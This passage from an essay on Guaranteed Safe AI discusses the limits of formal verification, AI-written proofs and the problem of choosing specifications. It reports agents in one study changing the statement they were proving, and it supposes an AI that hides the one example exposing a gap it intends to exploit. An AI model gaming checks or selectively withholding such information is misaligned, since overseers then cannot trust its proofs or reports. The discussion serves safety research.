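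*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names this talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive criticisms of the approach, and defends it against both. One sceptic in the comments dismissed the idea that anyone could verify important safety properties, and added that monitoring a system while it runs would be pointless if it really had a guarantee. The second point is mistaken, because a proof holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can check whether they still hold. The payment agent that relied on a morning copy of its budget shows why this matters. Another commenter thought that most of the plan was at an early stage but that AI could already help make ordinary software more secure, which is roughly what ARIA has since funded.

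Gödel's completeness theorem states that a sentence has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every possible situation that fits those axioms. An advocate of the approach claimed that, by this theorem, any safety property that a system really has also has a formal proof. That doesn't follow, because a property can hold in the real system without holding in every situation the axioms allow. Suppose the payment agent never pays anyone twice, but only because its suppliers never send the same bill twice. If the axioms don't cover the suppliers' habits, the property can't be proved from them. Adding an axiom about those habits would allow a proof, but somebody would have to know that the axiom was true, which is the problem Hatfield-Dodds raised.

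Participants in the same debate discussed a bet about formally verifying that nobody could pick a lock. They soon had to ask what counts as picking it, such as whether a robot arm that took the key from the owner's pocket would count. One of them observed that defining this was a large part of the task, so it made no sense to settle the definition before making the bet.

These criticisms make the 2014 decision look better where the alternative was to verify an AI's behaviour in the world, but they don't apply to every proof about self-modification. When Milawa's user replaces its checker, the proof compares two programs, so it needs no model of suppliers, microbes or locks.

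### Which part can people hand over to AI?

Soares and Fallenstein also favoured problems that people can't safely delegate to AI. They didn't apply this criterion to verification, but writing proofs clearly doesn't meet it, because people can safely delegate that work even to a supplier they distrust, as with proof-carrying code. Dalrymple and colleagues add that people need to understand only the proof checker's few hundred lines of code, not the proof.

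AI has become much better at program verification. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025), a leading advocate of the approach, reported that the success rate for automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in one year. He also reported success rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean for "vericoding", in which an AI generates formally verified code. Success here means that a checker accepted the result, so the figures don't show whether the specifications described the right behavior.

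They also don't show that AI can verify large systems. Lummis (2026) warned in *GSAI Seminar March 2026*, an announcement of a talk by Theodore Ehrenborg, that the most impressive AI-written proofs had been of mathematical theorems and that the same techniques don't carry over directly to software. The AI-written version of zlib was a real program with a proof, but the proof didn't cover the part that crashed.

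*May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a tool that spares users from writing specifications in formal logic. Before an AI writes a program, the tool's designers decide which functions are dangerous, such as those that open files. The tool attaches a condition to every call to one of these functions, and the AI has to prove that the condition holds. In a prototype that used Dafny, an AI's first attempt at the code provably avoided path traversal, a common weakness in which a specially written file name gives a program access to files outside its intended folder. The designers had still chosen which property to prove, and a program that satisfied it could delete everything inside the folder.

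If AI can write most proofs, a small group of safety researchers has even less reason to spend years writing them by hand than it had in 2014. But the checker has to be sound, and the AI must not be able to change what it is proving. Some of the agents in Banerjee and colleagues' annotation tasks changed what they were proving when no contract prevented it.

Choosing the specification is much harder to delegate. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. ARIA is therefore funding ways to help people write and examine these, and research on whose preferences they should reflect. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI can help depends on how reliable and well aligned it is.

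AI can do part of this work too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking it to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. Suppose the owner of the payment agent wants to limit spending to 100 a month. One version of the rule starts a new budget on the first of each month, and another counts the previous 30 days. An AI could point out that the first version lets the agent spend 100 on 31 January and another 100 the next day, while the second doesn't. The owner can quickly check this example and choose the rule she meant, but she can't check that the AI has shown her every important difference. An AI that intended to exploit a gap in the rule could give her dozens of accurate examples and omit the one that would reveal the gap.
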